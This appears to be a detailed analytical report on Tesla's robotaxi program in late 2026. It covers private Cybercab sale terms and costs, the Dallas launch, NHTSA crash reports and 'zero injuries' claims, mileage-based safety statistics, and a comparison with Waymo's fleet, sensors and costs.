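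Tesla's case for waiting is mainly about safety. Musk said in April that it would be wrong to deploy unsupervised cars on a very large scale when Tesla knew that version 15 would make them safer. In July he added the more self-interested reason that if a Tesla robotaxi injured even one person, it would make headlines worldwide and regulators would immediately restrict the company.

The supervised cars give some reason for caution. In August, a driver reported that a Tesla running version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active railroad crossing and nearly hit a train, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026). One driver's account doesn't show how often this happens, but Tesla would have to eliminate such mistakes, even if they are rare, before letting owners sleep while the car drives.

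Critics object to the way Tesla sells unsupervised driving, though they accept that the technology is difficult. Electrek called the April delay part of a decade-long pattern of overpromising. Tesla's explanations have changed along with the dates. It said it needed to validate its software, then to collect 10 billion miles of data, and then to finish version 15. Tesla also believed for years that Hardware 3 would be good enough, and owners with Hardware 4 have some reason to worry that they will be told their computers are inadequate too.

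The critics are right that Tesla's dates deserve little trust, but the 2027 target is easier to meet than the earlier ones. Tesla already operates driverless Model Ys, so it could meet the target by letting a few customers' cars drive unsupervised in one Texas service area. That could well happen by the end of June 2027 if Tesla releases version 15 and settles the insurance. A release that lets most owners stop watching the road on ordinary trips looks much further away.

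## What a private buyer can do with a Cybercab

Tesla does not expect other customers' cars to drive unsupervised before the spring of 2027, but it is offering private buyers a Cybercab that is supposed to do so on delivery. The offer addresses much of the complaint that a privately owned Cybercab would be useless, but Tesla would control where the car goes and whether it moves at all.

### The October objection

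On the day of the October call, Dow wrote that Tesla was planning to sell people a car they would not be able to use. The argument runs like this:

1. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so only software can drive it.
2. Tesla does not expect to give customers unsupervised driving until the second quarter of 2027.
3. Tesla wants to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026.
4. For several months, then, a buyer would own a car that neither the buyer nor the software could drive.

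The Cybercab was already carrying passengers around Austin without a driver. The software existed, and Tesla only had to agree to run it in a car that somebody else owned. It was still natural to link the two dates, since Tesla had given both in answer to the same shareholder question.

Tesla agreed to that in November. Under the terms it sent to invited buyers, a private Cybercab drives itself inside the service areas that Tesla enables. This answers the second premise, because the 2027 date applies to cars such as the Model Y, not the Cybercab. If Tesla delivers a Cybercab in December, its owner will have unsupervised driving months before anyone who bought a Model Y for that purpose.

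The first premise is still true, and Dow's conclusion is also true outside a service area. A Model Y owner who reaches the edge of the area can take the wheel, but a Cybercab owner cannot go any farther. Dow's conclusion still held inside the service area in early December, because Tesla had not finished the software that owners need to free a stuck car.

### What the car costs

*Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) gives the fullest account of the contract, based on initial sales agreements that Axios obtained. The car costs $29,990 before tax. The owner must also pay $299 a month for an Autonomy Subscription, without which the car does not drive.

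A buyer puts down a $1,000 non-refundable deposit. It holds a December delivery window, but Tesla does not guarantee the date, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026) reported that the order page listed Austin as the delivery location and that the purchase price included the first month's subscription.

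Over five years, the owner makes 59 monthly payments. The last column shows what the car would cost at $115 a month, a fee Musk has suggested.

| | At $299 a month | At $115 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $29,990 | $29,990 |
| 59 payments | $17,641 | $6,785 |
| Total | $47,631 | $36,775 |

These totals assume that the deposit counts toward the price and that the fee never changes. They leave out tax, insurance, charging and repairs, including those for crash damage.

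Musk called the $299 monthly fee too high soon after orders opened. According to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026), he based the lower figure on what owners of other Teslas pay for FSD and connectivity. He could presumably have the price changed, but Levin still gave it as $299 on December 3.

TechSpot points out that the five-year total is more than the price of a new Model 3 or Model Y, either of which can go anywhere in the country. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Cybercab, because its subscription includes the driving software and, according to Muller, covers routine maintenance, tires and windshield replacements. A Model Y owner pays for tires separately, and FSD at $99 a month would add $5,940 over five years. But FSD is optional in a Model Y, which also has room for a family.

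People usually subtract a car's expected resale value when they work out what it will cost them. Almost any driver could use a five-year-old Model Y, but a used Cybercab will be worth something only to a person who lives in a service area, is willing to pay for the subscription, and has Tesla's permission to take the car over. Nobody knows yet what that person would pay, so a prudent buyer would assume a very low resale value.

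### Where the car will go

The order page lists eight cities, according to Potter in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*. They are Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. In each city, the car works only in the areas Tesla has opened, which may be smaller than its marketing maps suggest.

Suppose an owner lives and works inside the Austin area. Her Cybercab can take her to the office every morning while she reads. On Sunday she wants to visit her parents, who live three miles beyond the boundary. She can't drive those miles herself, so the car either won't make the trip or will drop her at the boundary, where she has to find another ride.

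Visiting a friend in Dallas is no easier, even though Dallas is also on the list. The car would have to cross a long stretch of Texas between the two service areas, and Muller reports that the agreements restrict road trips or require Tesla's approval for them. So for most households the Cybercab could only be a second car, though it could be a first car for people who seldom leave the middle of town.

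Tesla also reserves the right to change the areas after the sale. EconoTimes notes that the map for personal use may differ from the one for Tesla's taxis, so a buyer can't be sure of coverage at home just because a Tesla taxi will pick her up there. Tesla will probably enlarge the areas over time, since it wants to sell more cars and rides. But if it withdrew from her neighborhood, even for a good reason such as a dangerous intersection, her car could not leave the driveway. She would have the same problem if she took a job in a city that Tesla doesn't serve.

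The owner could also hail one of Tesla's taxis for many of the same trips, and in Austin it might well be a Cybercab. The $47,631 in the table is about $26 a day over five years. At a hypothetical fare of $10, that would cover roughly 18 rides a week, with no insurance to arrange and no deposit to lose. Owning the car makes sense for someone who rides more than that, or who values having it parked outside with her own things in it. Its 20.1 cubic feet of cargo space is generous for a two-seater. For many other people in a service area, the taxi would be the better deal.

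### Getting a stuck car moving

On the way home one evening, the same owner's Cybercab stops at roadworks and can't get past them. She can't take the wheel and drive on, as she would in a Model Y, so she has to get help.

EconoTimes reports that the subscription includes remote support and roadside assistance, and TechSpot reports that it covers towing. Owners will not get the remote driving that Tesla's staff use to free the company's own taxis when they are stuck. 凤凰网 reported that Tesla is developing separate software and tools for owners.

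It isn't clear why Tesla needs the owner's help if its subscription already includes remote support. "Remote support" may mean only talking to the owner and sending a truck. Or Tesla may be willing to drive a few private cars remotely but not thousands, since it would need staff on call for every one. According to Levin, Musk said an owner might be unable to rescue the car without the new software, which suggests that Tesla doesn't consider its existing support enough.

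Until the software is ready, a Cybercab owner stuck in a blocked lane may have to wait for Tesla's staff to free the car or for a tow truck to arrive. The subscription pays for towing, but a driver with a steering wheel would rarely need a tow truck to get past some traffic cones. An owner who had to wait for one every month would soon stop relying on the car to get to work.

Tesla has not explained how the owner's tool will work. The simplest version might let the owner choose between moves that the software proposes, such as backing up or going around. A more powerful one would let her steer at walking pace, perhaps with a handheld controller. This is plausible, since Potter mentions that a hidden joystick control in the Cybercab has already drawn scrutiny. But giving every owner some manual control could weaken Tesla's case that the car has no human driver. A tool that works only at very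 low speed, and only after the car has stopped, would weaken that case less.

### Who may ride, and for what

Owners generally may not lend the car to anyone without riding along, though Muller says Tesla can authorize exceptions through its app. This limit is surprising for a car without a steering wheel, since much of the appeal of a self-driving car is that it can carry people who can't drive, such as a child going to school or a grandparent with failing eyesight. A Cybercab owner would need Tesla's approval to send either of them alone, and could not ride with both at once because the car has only two seats.

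Tesla has a sensible reason to be careful at first. It can tell the person who signed the agreement what to do if the car gets stuck, but a teenager riding alone has had no such instructions. If Tesla readily approves exceptions, owners may hardly notice the rule, but they would have little recourse if it refused.

The contract also bars owners from using the car for ride-hailing, delivery or rental without Tesla's authorization. TechSpot describes this as a ban that extends to Tesla's own network, while EconoTimes and Muller say Tesla can permit these uses. The effect on the first buyers is the same either way, because Tesla was selling the car for personal use and had not opened its network to customers' cars. The difference could matter once Tesla does open it. Musk told the December meeting that the arrangement would resemble a mix of Uber and Airbnb, but did not say when it would begin.

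When Musk said in 2024 that a Cybercab could earn fares for its owner, he did not mention a subscription. The first buyers will pay $299 a month without earning fares, and any who expect future fares to cover that cost are betting that Tesla will meet another target date.

Even with permission, an owner would have to work for the income, because under the November terms owners are responsible for cleaning. Musk told an investor who wanted to own a Cybercab that "the taxi life is a hard life", Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. He warned that every kind of bodily fluid ends up on the seats.

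### Crashes and insurance

Tesla requires owners to buy their own insurance, although they cannot drive the car. Muller found it unclear which insurers would cover a privately owned driverless car and how Tesla and the owner would divide liability after a crash.

Insurers usually base premiums on the driver's age, record and habits. These are of little use for a Cybercab, because the same software drives every one. An insurer would want to know how often cars driven by that software crash, and Tesla has far more of that data than anyone else. Some insurers may refuse to cover the car at first, and others may charge much more because of the uncertainty. If the software proves safer than human drivers, premiums could eventually be low.

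If a private Cybercab hits a cyclist, the cyclist could claim against the owner's insurance, sue Tesla, or both. The owner would have a strong argument that she was not at fault, since she was not driving and had no brake to press. Her argument would be weaker if she had let dirt build up on a camera. The subscription helps her a little, because Tesla handles the tires and routine maintenance and could not easily blame her for neglecting them.

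An owner might win that argument and still spend a year dealing with lawyers and insurers. Before ordering, a buyer would want a written insurance quote, so she knows what the car will cost her, and a clear statement of what Tesla pays for when its software causes a crash.

### Stopping payment or selling the car

A Cybercab owner who cancels the Autonomy Subscription can't use the car on public roads, whereas a Model Y owner who cancels FSD can still drive the car. The Cybercab owner also can't use it on public roads if Tesla suspends the account, which it can do when an owner violates the agreement. TechSpot reports that Tesla gives no partial refund for the rest of the month, whether the owner cancels or Tesla cuts off access.

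Tesla can also raise the fee with 30 days' notice, and an owner who keeps using the service after the terms change has agreed to the change. Tesla promises FSD Supervised subscribers a month's notice of price changes too, but they can refuse a higher price and drive themselves. If the Cybercab fee went from $299 to $399 a month, an owner would have to pay another $1,200 a year, park the car for good or try to sell it.

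A private buyer would need Tesla's permission to sell or transfer the car. An owner who does so without permission faces a penalty of at least $50,000, about two-thirds more than the car cost, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. That gives Tesla an unusually strong position in any dispute, because an owner who believes she has kept to the agreement might still have to argue her case while the car is disabled.

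Tesla imposed a similar penalty on the first buyers of the Cybertruck, its pickup, who risked a charge of $50,000 or more if they resold it within a year. Tesla removed that rule as it began selling the truck more widely, according to Teslarati's *Tesla quietly removes no-resale policy from Cybertruck sales agreement*. The rule was probably meant to stop people from reselling a scarce vehicle at a profit, so Tesla may also relax the Cybercab rule once anyone can order one. But Tesla has another reason to keep some control over the Cybercab, because it has to keep driving the car for whoever buys it next.

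Tesla would gain little by treating its first owners badly, because there will be only a few of them, many will probably talk about the car in public, and Tesla wants to sell many more. That gives an owner some protection in 2027, but it is less reassuring for someone who plans to keep the car for ten years. Potter estimates that this would cost about $65,600 if the fee doesn't change.

### If NHTSA finds the car noncompliant

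No published account of the sales agreement mentions a promise by Tesla to do more for owners than a recall would. A Cybercab recall might end with owners getting a refund minus depreciation.

A refund might not cover all the owner's costs. If she returned the car after a year, she would have made 11 subscription payments, or $3,289, and a refund of the purchase price might not include them. She would also have paid for insurance and perhaps a home charger. But she would have had a year's use of the car, and a refund could be welcome if used Cybercabs were hard to sell.

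The wait for a repair or refund could matter more to her. Owners can usually keep driving a recalled car until the manufacturer fixes it, but a Cybercab owner could keep using hers only as long as Tesla kept the software running. If Tesla stopped the cars in the meantime, on its own or by agreement with NHTSA, she couldn't use hers and would have to ask Tesla whether she still owed $299 for the month.

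State governments could also create difficulties for owners. Texas requires driverless taxi companies to get authorization, but that requirement does not clearly apply to a person riding to work in her own Cybercab. Muller says it is unclear how governments will regulate personally owned robotaxis. A state could decide that the owner needs no special permission, or that Tesla is responsible for every car its software drives, or it could impose new conditions after the first owners have paid.

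## The Dallas service and the robotaxi safety record

Tesla started Cybercab rides in Dallas on about November 19, 2026, within the month that Elluswamy had named on the October call. Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that riders order the car through the Robotaxi app, which had been sending them Model Ys since the spring. Kothari did not say how many Cybercabs Tesla had brought to the city, what a ride cost or how long people waited, so the best guide to the Dallas service is how the Model Ys had performed there.

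### Seven months of Model Ys in Dallas

Tesla opened its Dallas and Houston services on April 18. The Dallas service area covered part of the central city, from downtown north to Northwest Highway, according to Dallas Innovates' *Tesla Launches Robotaxis in Dallas and Houston*. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) put the area at about the same size as Houston's 24 square miles, while EnergyCapital HTX put it at 31 square miles. Both figures are comparable to a square five or six miles on a side.

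The introductory fare was $3.25 plus $1 a mile, according to KERA News (2026), which comes to $6.75 for a 3.5-mile trip. EnergyCapital HTX reported that the first three Dallas rides logged by an online tracker averaged 3.5 miles and $7.96. Taxes or fees may explain the difference. FOX 4 News' *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Dallas* noted that Tesla had not published permanent prices, so Cybercab riders in November may have paid a different fare.

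In April the Dallas cars ran from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m., according to AllMind AI's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Dallas*, a summary of the FOX 4 story. Tesla cut the end of service to 10 p.m. in August and had extended it to midnight by late October. By November 19 it was offering rides around the clock in every city it served, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The Cybercab therefore seems to have arrived in Dallas at about the time the service went to 24 hours.

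Reuters tried Tesla's robotaxi service in the weeks after it opened in Dallas and Houston and found long waits and sometimes no cars at all. Its reporter took three rides in Dallas to a downtown destination inside the advertised service area, and each time the car dropped him about 15 minutes' walk away, according to the Reuters story on GDN Online. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' questions about this. Tesla may have improved the service since, but nobody has published a similar test of the Dallas Cybercabs.

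### What a launch shows about scale

Tesla can launch in a city with a single car. Soon after the April openings, EVwire reported that a tracking website showed about one active vehicle in each of the two cities. If one car works a 20-hour day and each ride takes half an hour, including the drive to the pickup, it can give at most 40 rides a day in a metropolitan area of several million people.

A launch shows that Tesla has the state's permission, has prepared an area, and trusts its software to drive there with nobody in the car. It is weak evidence of how many people can get a ride. Judging that would require data on how many cars are on the road at the same time, how many rides they complete, and how long people wait on a Friday evening.

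In early September, Reuters found 420 Tesla autonomous vehicles in Texas registration records. This count is a poor guide to how many are in service, because a registered car may be parked or still in testing.

Austin provides better evidence that Tesla can expand after a launch. 新浪汽车 reported that on October 14 the company announced it had more than 300 Cybercabs in service there, eight times as many as 30 days earlier. The figure is Tesla's own, but the increase is large even if some of those cars were idle on a given day. If the Dallas fleet grew as fast, it would have hundreds of Cybercabs by early 2027. Growth there might be slower, since Tesla builds the car in Austin and probably has more staff there to deal with stuck cars.

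### Where Tesla operates, and with whose permission

Tesla needs two state permissions to run driverless taxis in Texas, one of which is an ordinary ride-hailing license. TeslaMagz reported that the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation had given Tesla Robotaxi LLC the same status as Uber and Lyft, under a statewide permit valid until August 6, 2026. Tesla has presumably renewed it, because it was still carrying passengers in November.

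The other is the Department of Motor Vehicles authorization for cars without drivers. Governor Greg Abbott signed the law behind it in June 2025, just before Tesla's first robotaxi rides. *Tesla launches robotaxi service in Austin*, aggregoctt's repost of a news story from that month, says a group of Democratic lawmakers had asked Tesla to wait until the law was due to take effect in September. Tesla did not wait, and by the time the requirement took effect in May 2026, it had been running driverless cars in Austin for four months and had opened service in Dallas and Houston.

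This helps explain why Tesla has concentrated on Texas and Florida. Kothari says the two states have fewer regulatory obstacles, so Tesla can add cars and expand its service areas more quickly. The table shows where Tesla was carrying passengers in early December.

| City | Vehicles | Human monitor or driver aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, Dallas | Cybercab and Model Y | No |
| Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio | Model Y | No |
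| Miami, Orlando, Tampa | Model Y | No |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Model Y | Yes |

Tesla planned to add the Cybercab in Miami on December 10, and Musk named Las Vegas and Arizona as the next markets. Tesla had just extended its Austin service area to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park.

Kothari puts the Bay Area drivers down to California's rules, though Waymo runs driverless taxis there under the same rules.

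Tesla also tests Cybercabs that have a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a human supervisor. Loynds mentions these cars in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. A crash report on "a Cybercab" may therefore concern one of these supervised cars and not a driverless taxi.

### Whether Tesla has driven 10 million driverless miles

On December 2 Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari found it unclear whether the total included supervised rides or testing before paid rides began. Earlier figures suggest that it probably included miles from at least one of these.

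| Date in 2026 | Total miles | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | 380,000 | Unsupervised |
| September 3 | 1 million | Unsupervised |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million | Driverless |
| October 18 | 3.1 million | Seven cities, some in California |
| December 2 | Over 10 million | "Autonomous" |

The July figure comes from *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026), and the September 3 figure from *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). The end-of-September total comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla. The October figure is from Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, as summarized in *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (DoNews, 2026), a brief that the Chinese outlet labels as machine-generated.

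If all 10 million miles were driverless, Tesla drove about 8 million of them in the nine weeks after September. That is roughly 127,000 miles a day, more than three times its September average.

The fleet may have been large enough for that. Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on public records and rider reports, counted more than 1,300 vehicles in early December. That count seems to include the Bay Area, where Tesla had more than 500 cars in April, all with drivers. If the Bay Area fleet is still about that size, roughly 800 cars were left for driverless service, and each would have had to cover about 160 miles a day, which a busy taxi can do. But Tesla would have needed all 800 from the beginning of October, when it was still adding Cybercabs in Austin.

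It is possible but unlikely that all 10 million miles were driverless. Tesla's October report had already counted miles in California, and the new total may well include them too. 新浪汽车 called the 10 million miles driverless in its report on the December 3 shareholder meeting, but the Chinese name for the Robotaxi service contains the word "driverless", so this may only mean miles driven by the service.

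The distinction matters for safety. When a human sits behind the wheel, a trip without a crash may be to the human's credit.

### "Zero injuries"

Musk told the December meeting that he knew of "zero injuries", according to Modern Robotics & A.I., and Tesla gave the 10-million-mile figure at the same event. Tesla's published no-injury claim covers 3.1 million miles, not 10 million, from January 22 to October 18, 2026. For that period, the company also reports no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists.

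A driverless record can reasonably start on January 22, when Tesla first removed monitors in Austin, but that start date leaves out the injuries from the previous seven months.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires Tesla to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 from Austin. It first reported that a July 2025 crash involved only property damage, then told NHTSA in December that the crash had caused minor injuries and hospitalization, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Another crash in July 2025 also caused minor injuries.

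For most of this time, the public could not find out what had happened in the crashes. Fortune (2026) explained that NHTSA's confidentiality provisions let a company report a crash but withhold the description as business information. Tesla did so every time, and Electrek found that no other operator of self-driving cars had. In May 2026, Tesla released the descriptions of all 17 crashes it had reported by then.

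The crashes were mostly mild, and the record Tesla had kept secret for months would mostly have helped the company. Electrek, which had criticized the secrecy, concluded that most of the crashes were not the fault of Tesla's system. The average speed was 5.9 miles an hour, according to EVwire, and in several cases the Tesla was stopped when another car, a bus or a scooter ran into it.

The driverless crashes are harder to reconcile with "zero injuries". Motorhead counted 24 of them in the NHTSA reports through the end of September, plus 19 with a monitor aboard. One of the 24, in August or September, caused an injury that required hospitalization. If Motorhead classified that crash correctly, a driverless Tesla taxi was involved in a crash that hurt someone during the period for which Tesla reports no injuries.

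Tesla may be counting only injuries it blames on its own car. 新浪汽车 reports Tesla's claim as saying that the service "caused" no injuries, which would leave out a passenger hurt when another driver hit the taxi. The machine-generated DoNews brief instead says that nobody was injured.

It is also possible that the injured person was in a test car. Loynds describes a Cybercab crash in Austin at 5 miles an hour that caused a minor injury and a hospital visit, but does not say whether the car had a supervisor. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish account of the same reports, says that both Cybercab crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard. A crash at 5 miles an hour does not fit that description, so either at least one account is wrong or they describe different crashes.

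Tesla could clarify its "zero injuries" claim by saying how it counts injuries and which crashes it left out. Until it does, the claim is best read as meaning that its software has not seriously hurt anyone. That may be true, and nothing in the reports contradicts it.

### What the crash reports show

The Cybercab had eight reported crashes in its first two months. Four involved driverless cars, all in Austin, and four involved supervised ones. Loynds lists a car that hit a pothole at 5 miles an hour, one that another driver hit in a parking lot, and one that crossed a sidewalk at 3 miles an hour and drove off the curb. The most worrying was a 53-mile-an-hour collision with a passenger car in Florida, for which Tesla listed the injuries as "unknown".

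Based on Tesla's own mileage figures, the robotaxis' driverless crash rate fell by more than half after late July. Motorhead argues that the robotaxis are getting worse, because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but Tesla was also driving much more. By late July it had covered 380,000 driverless miles with nine crashes, or one every 42,000 miles. Over the next ten weeks or so it drove about 1.6 million miles with 15 crashes, or one every 107,000. The dates do not match exactly, so these rates are approximate.

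Elluswamy's claim in July of "zero notable incidents" depends heavily on the word "notable". The reports for mid-June to mid-July list two crashes involving driverless Teslas. According to EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026), both Teslas were stationary and empty, and a human in another vehicle was to blame each time.

The robotaxis' total number of crashes is hard to compare with human drivers'. KERA News cited an estimate by Fortune that the robotaxis crashed four times as often as people do, but that estimate dates from the period with monitors aboard. The robotaxi total also includes minor collisions that a human driver probably wouldn't report, such as one Tesla reported with an SUV at 0.4 miles an hour. Injuries make for a fairer comparison because people report them more often, though by no means always.

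### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla's staff were driving the car remotely in five of the 43 crashes, three of them since January 22, and Motorhead considers Tesla at fault in all five. In four, the taxi had stopped or could not continue by itself before the remote driver took over. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one from July 2025, when a monitor was still aboard and had asked for help. The remote operator sped up, drove over a curb and hit a metal fence.

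In two of the five reports, Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the written description, not in the field for who was driving. While Tesla withheld the descriptions, a reader of those two reports would have thought the software was in control.

Loynds writes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision. That is true of any set of crash reports, because they cover only takeovers that end in a crash. The risk of remote driving also depends on how often Tesla does it, which the company has not said. Five low-speed crashes would be a decent record if its staff had moved stuck cars 50,000 times, but a bad one if they had done so only 500 times.

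Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. A level 4 car has to reach a safe stop without human help, and Motorhead accepts that Tesla's cars can meet that definition even if a human drives them away afterwards. But Tesla's trained staff have hit fences and poles while trying to free stuck cars. These crashes add to the doubts about selling the Cybercab to private owners, whose own tool for freeing a stuck car was still unfinished.

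### How much 10 million miles can prove

If injuries happen at a steady average rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of seeing none in *m* million miles is e^(−*rm*). That chance falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3, so after *m* million miles without an injury, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*m*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Miles without an event | 95% upper bound, per million miles |
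|---|---|
| 380,000 | 7.9 |
| 3.1 million | 1.0 |
| 10 million | 0.3 |
| 300 million | 0.01 |

In July, Tesla announced that it had covered 380,000 miles without an incident. Live in the Future calculated that an ordinary human driver would have had about a 35% chance of doing the same, so the distance was too short to be strong evidence of safety.

The later figures are more informative about injuries. In its October report, Tesla estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same 3.1 million miles, or about 2.9 per million. If that is right, average drivers would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

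The result is weaker but still holds if the disputed injury is counted as one injury crash in the nearly 2 million driverless miles to the end of September. At Tesla's rate for human drivers, that distance would produce about six injury crashes, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 2%. Whether the true number is zero or one therefore matters more for judging how openly Tesla reports than how safely its cars drive.

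Tesla's human benchmark is questionable, though, because it includes injuries on highways and at 3 a.m., where and when Tesla's taxis mostly did not run. A fair benchmark would cover the same streets at the same hours, and the expected number of injuries might be well below nine.

Ten million miles is too few to show much about the risk of death. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, including their own deaths. Robotaxis as deadly as human drivers would therefore have a 90% chance of covering 10 million miles without a death, and robotaxis ten times as deadly would still have a 37% chance. Tesla would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars beat the human rate. That is more than the 220 million driverless miles in the safety analysis that Waymo (2026) published in June.

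The formula also assumes a constant rate, but Tesla keeps changing the service. A new version of the software may be safer than the last or may bring back an old mistake. According to its published hours, the Dallas service had never run between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. before Tesla extended it to 24 hours. Tesla's safety data end on October 18, a month before the first Cybercab rides in Dallas.

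## How Tesla's robotaxi business compares with Waymo's

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is several times larger nationally than Tesla's service and has much better evidence that its cars are safe. Tesla's car is cheaper, and its Texas plant could in principle build more Cybercabs in two weeks than Waymo has vehicles. How the two compare depends on whether one looks at their current businesses or the ones they could have in a few years.

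### Size in late 2026

Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet. On October 20, Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars, which together provided more than half a million paid rides a week. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, gave a range of 4,000 to 4,500 cars.

| Measure | Waymo | Tesla | Comparable? |
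|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles | 4,000–4,500 (October 20) | About 800 (early December) | Roughly; both are outside estimates |
| US cities | 15 (October 30) | 8 (early December) | Roughly; Tesla's count lists Dallas and Fort Worth separately |
| Paid rides a week | Over 500,000 (October 20) | About 70,000 (mid-October) | No; Tesla's figure is estimated from mileage |
| Driverless miles a week | 3.9 million (April–June average) | 558,000 (best week to mid-October) | No; different periods |
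| Total driverless miles | Over 300 million (October 29) | 3.1 million (October 18) | Roughly |

The number of Waymo cities comes from *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), Waymo's total mileage from *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026), and the weekly mileages from *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

The estimate of Tesla's rides uses Waymo's data from California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed the state regulator's data for the third quarter and found that Waymo's cars had a rider aboard for about 52% of their miles and that the average ride was 4.25 miles. If the same figures apply to Tesla, 558,000 miles a week is about 68,000 rides. The same calculation for Waymo's 3.9 million miles gives about 480,000 rides, close to the reported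 half a million.

Lambert concluded that Waymo drove about seven times as many driverless miles as Tesla. The real gap in October was probably wider, because Waymo's published mileage covers only Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla may have narrowed the gap since then, but its 10-million-mile total from December is too unclear to show by how much.

Tesla compares better with Waymo in Austin. In the week ending October 18, its cars drove 438,000 miles there with no monitor aboard, while Waymo averaged 406,000 a week in the spring. Musk said it "was never a real contest". Lambert objected that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with a Waymo average that was months old. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so a fair comparison for that week won't be possible until about the end of March 2027. Even if Waymo was still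 slightly ahead, Tesla had grown in nine months from a few driverless cars in Austin to roughly Waymo's size there.

### The two services in Dallas

Waymo started carrying people from a waiting list in Dallas in February 2026, two months before Tesla opened there. Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people from the list by August 4, when it let anyone in the city order a ride.

Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had 100 cars in Dallas in early September and a service area of 130 square kilometers, or about 50 square miles (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). News outlets put Tesla's Dallas service area at 24 to 31 square miles when it opened, though Tesla may have enlarged it since.

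Waymo's published mileage leaves out Dallas, so its mileage there can only be roughly compared with Tesla's. Bloomberg's estimates for the five areas Waymo does report add up to at least 3,100 cars, which works out to about 1,250 miles per car per week. At that rate, Waymo's 100 Dallas cars would cover 125,000 miles a week. Tesla's driverless cars covered about 120,000 miles in their best week in all cities outside Austin combined. Waymo was therefore probably well ahead in Dallas before the Cybercab arrived, even if its cars were less busy there than in older markets.

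In August, Waymo was testing driverless cars at the terminals of Dallas Love Field airport and was about to test them on the city's freeways. If it opens both to riders, it could offer airport trips, which are among the more valuable in the taxi business. Tesla's taxis have largely stayed off highways.

### Sensors and maps

Cameras record color and fine detail, which lets software read signs and traffic lights, but the software has to work out distance from the images. Lidar measures distance directly by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog better than light does, and it also measures how fast an object is moving. Waymo's sixth-generation system, which it is installing in its newer vehicles, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

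Using several kinds of sensor helps because they fail in different conditions. If low sun blinds a camera, lidar can still detect a pedestrian in front of the car. Musk has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to decide which to use when their readings conflict. He also points out that people drive with their eyes. This shows that vision can be enough for driving, but it doesn't show that Tesla's cameras and software already match a human's eyes and brain.

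Waymo also makes a detailed three-dimensional map of an area before it carries passengers there. The map records lanes, curbs, signs and crosswalks, so the software has this information in advance and can focus on detecting what has changed. Making and updating these maps adds work in every new city. Tesla designed its software to depend much less on such maps, which should make expansion cheaper. But Tesla still prepares each area before opening it, so it has not yet gained the full benefit of this design.

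### What a cheaper car is worth

Tesla sells the Cybercab for $29,990 but has not disclosed what it costs to build. Waymo has not published its vehicle costs either, but it surely pays much more per vehicle than Tesla because it buys finished cars from another manufacturer and then adds sensors and computers. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) describes a plant in Mesa, Arizona, where Waymo and the car-parts company Magna were to add this equipment to thousands of Jaguar I-Paces.

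If a Waymo costs $70,000 more than a Cybercab and both last 300,000 miles, the difference is 23 cents a mile. If the cars carry a passenger for 52% of their miles, the difference is about $1.90 on a 4.25-mile ride, which would cost $7.50 under Tesla's introductory fare in Dallas. Saving a quarter of the fare would let Tesla charge less than Waymo or keep a good profit at the same price.

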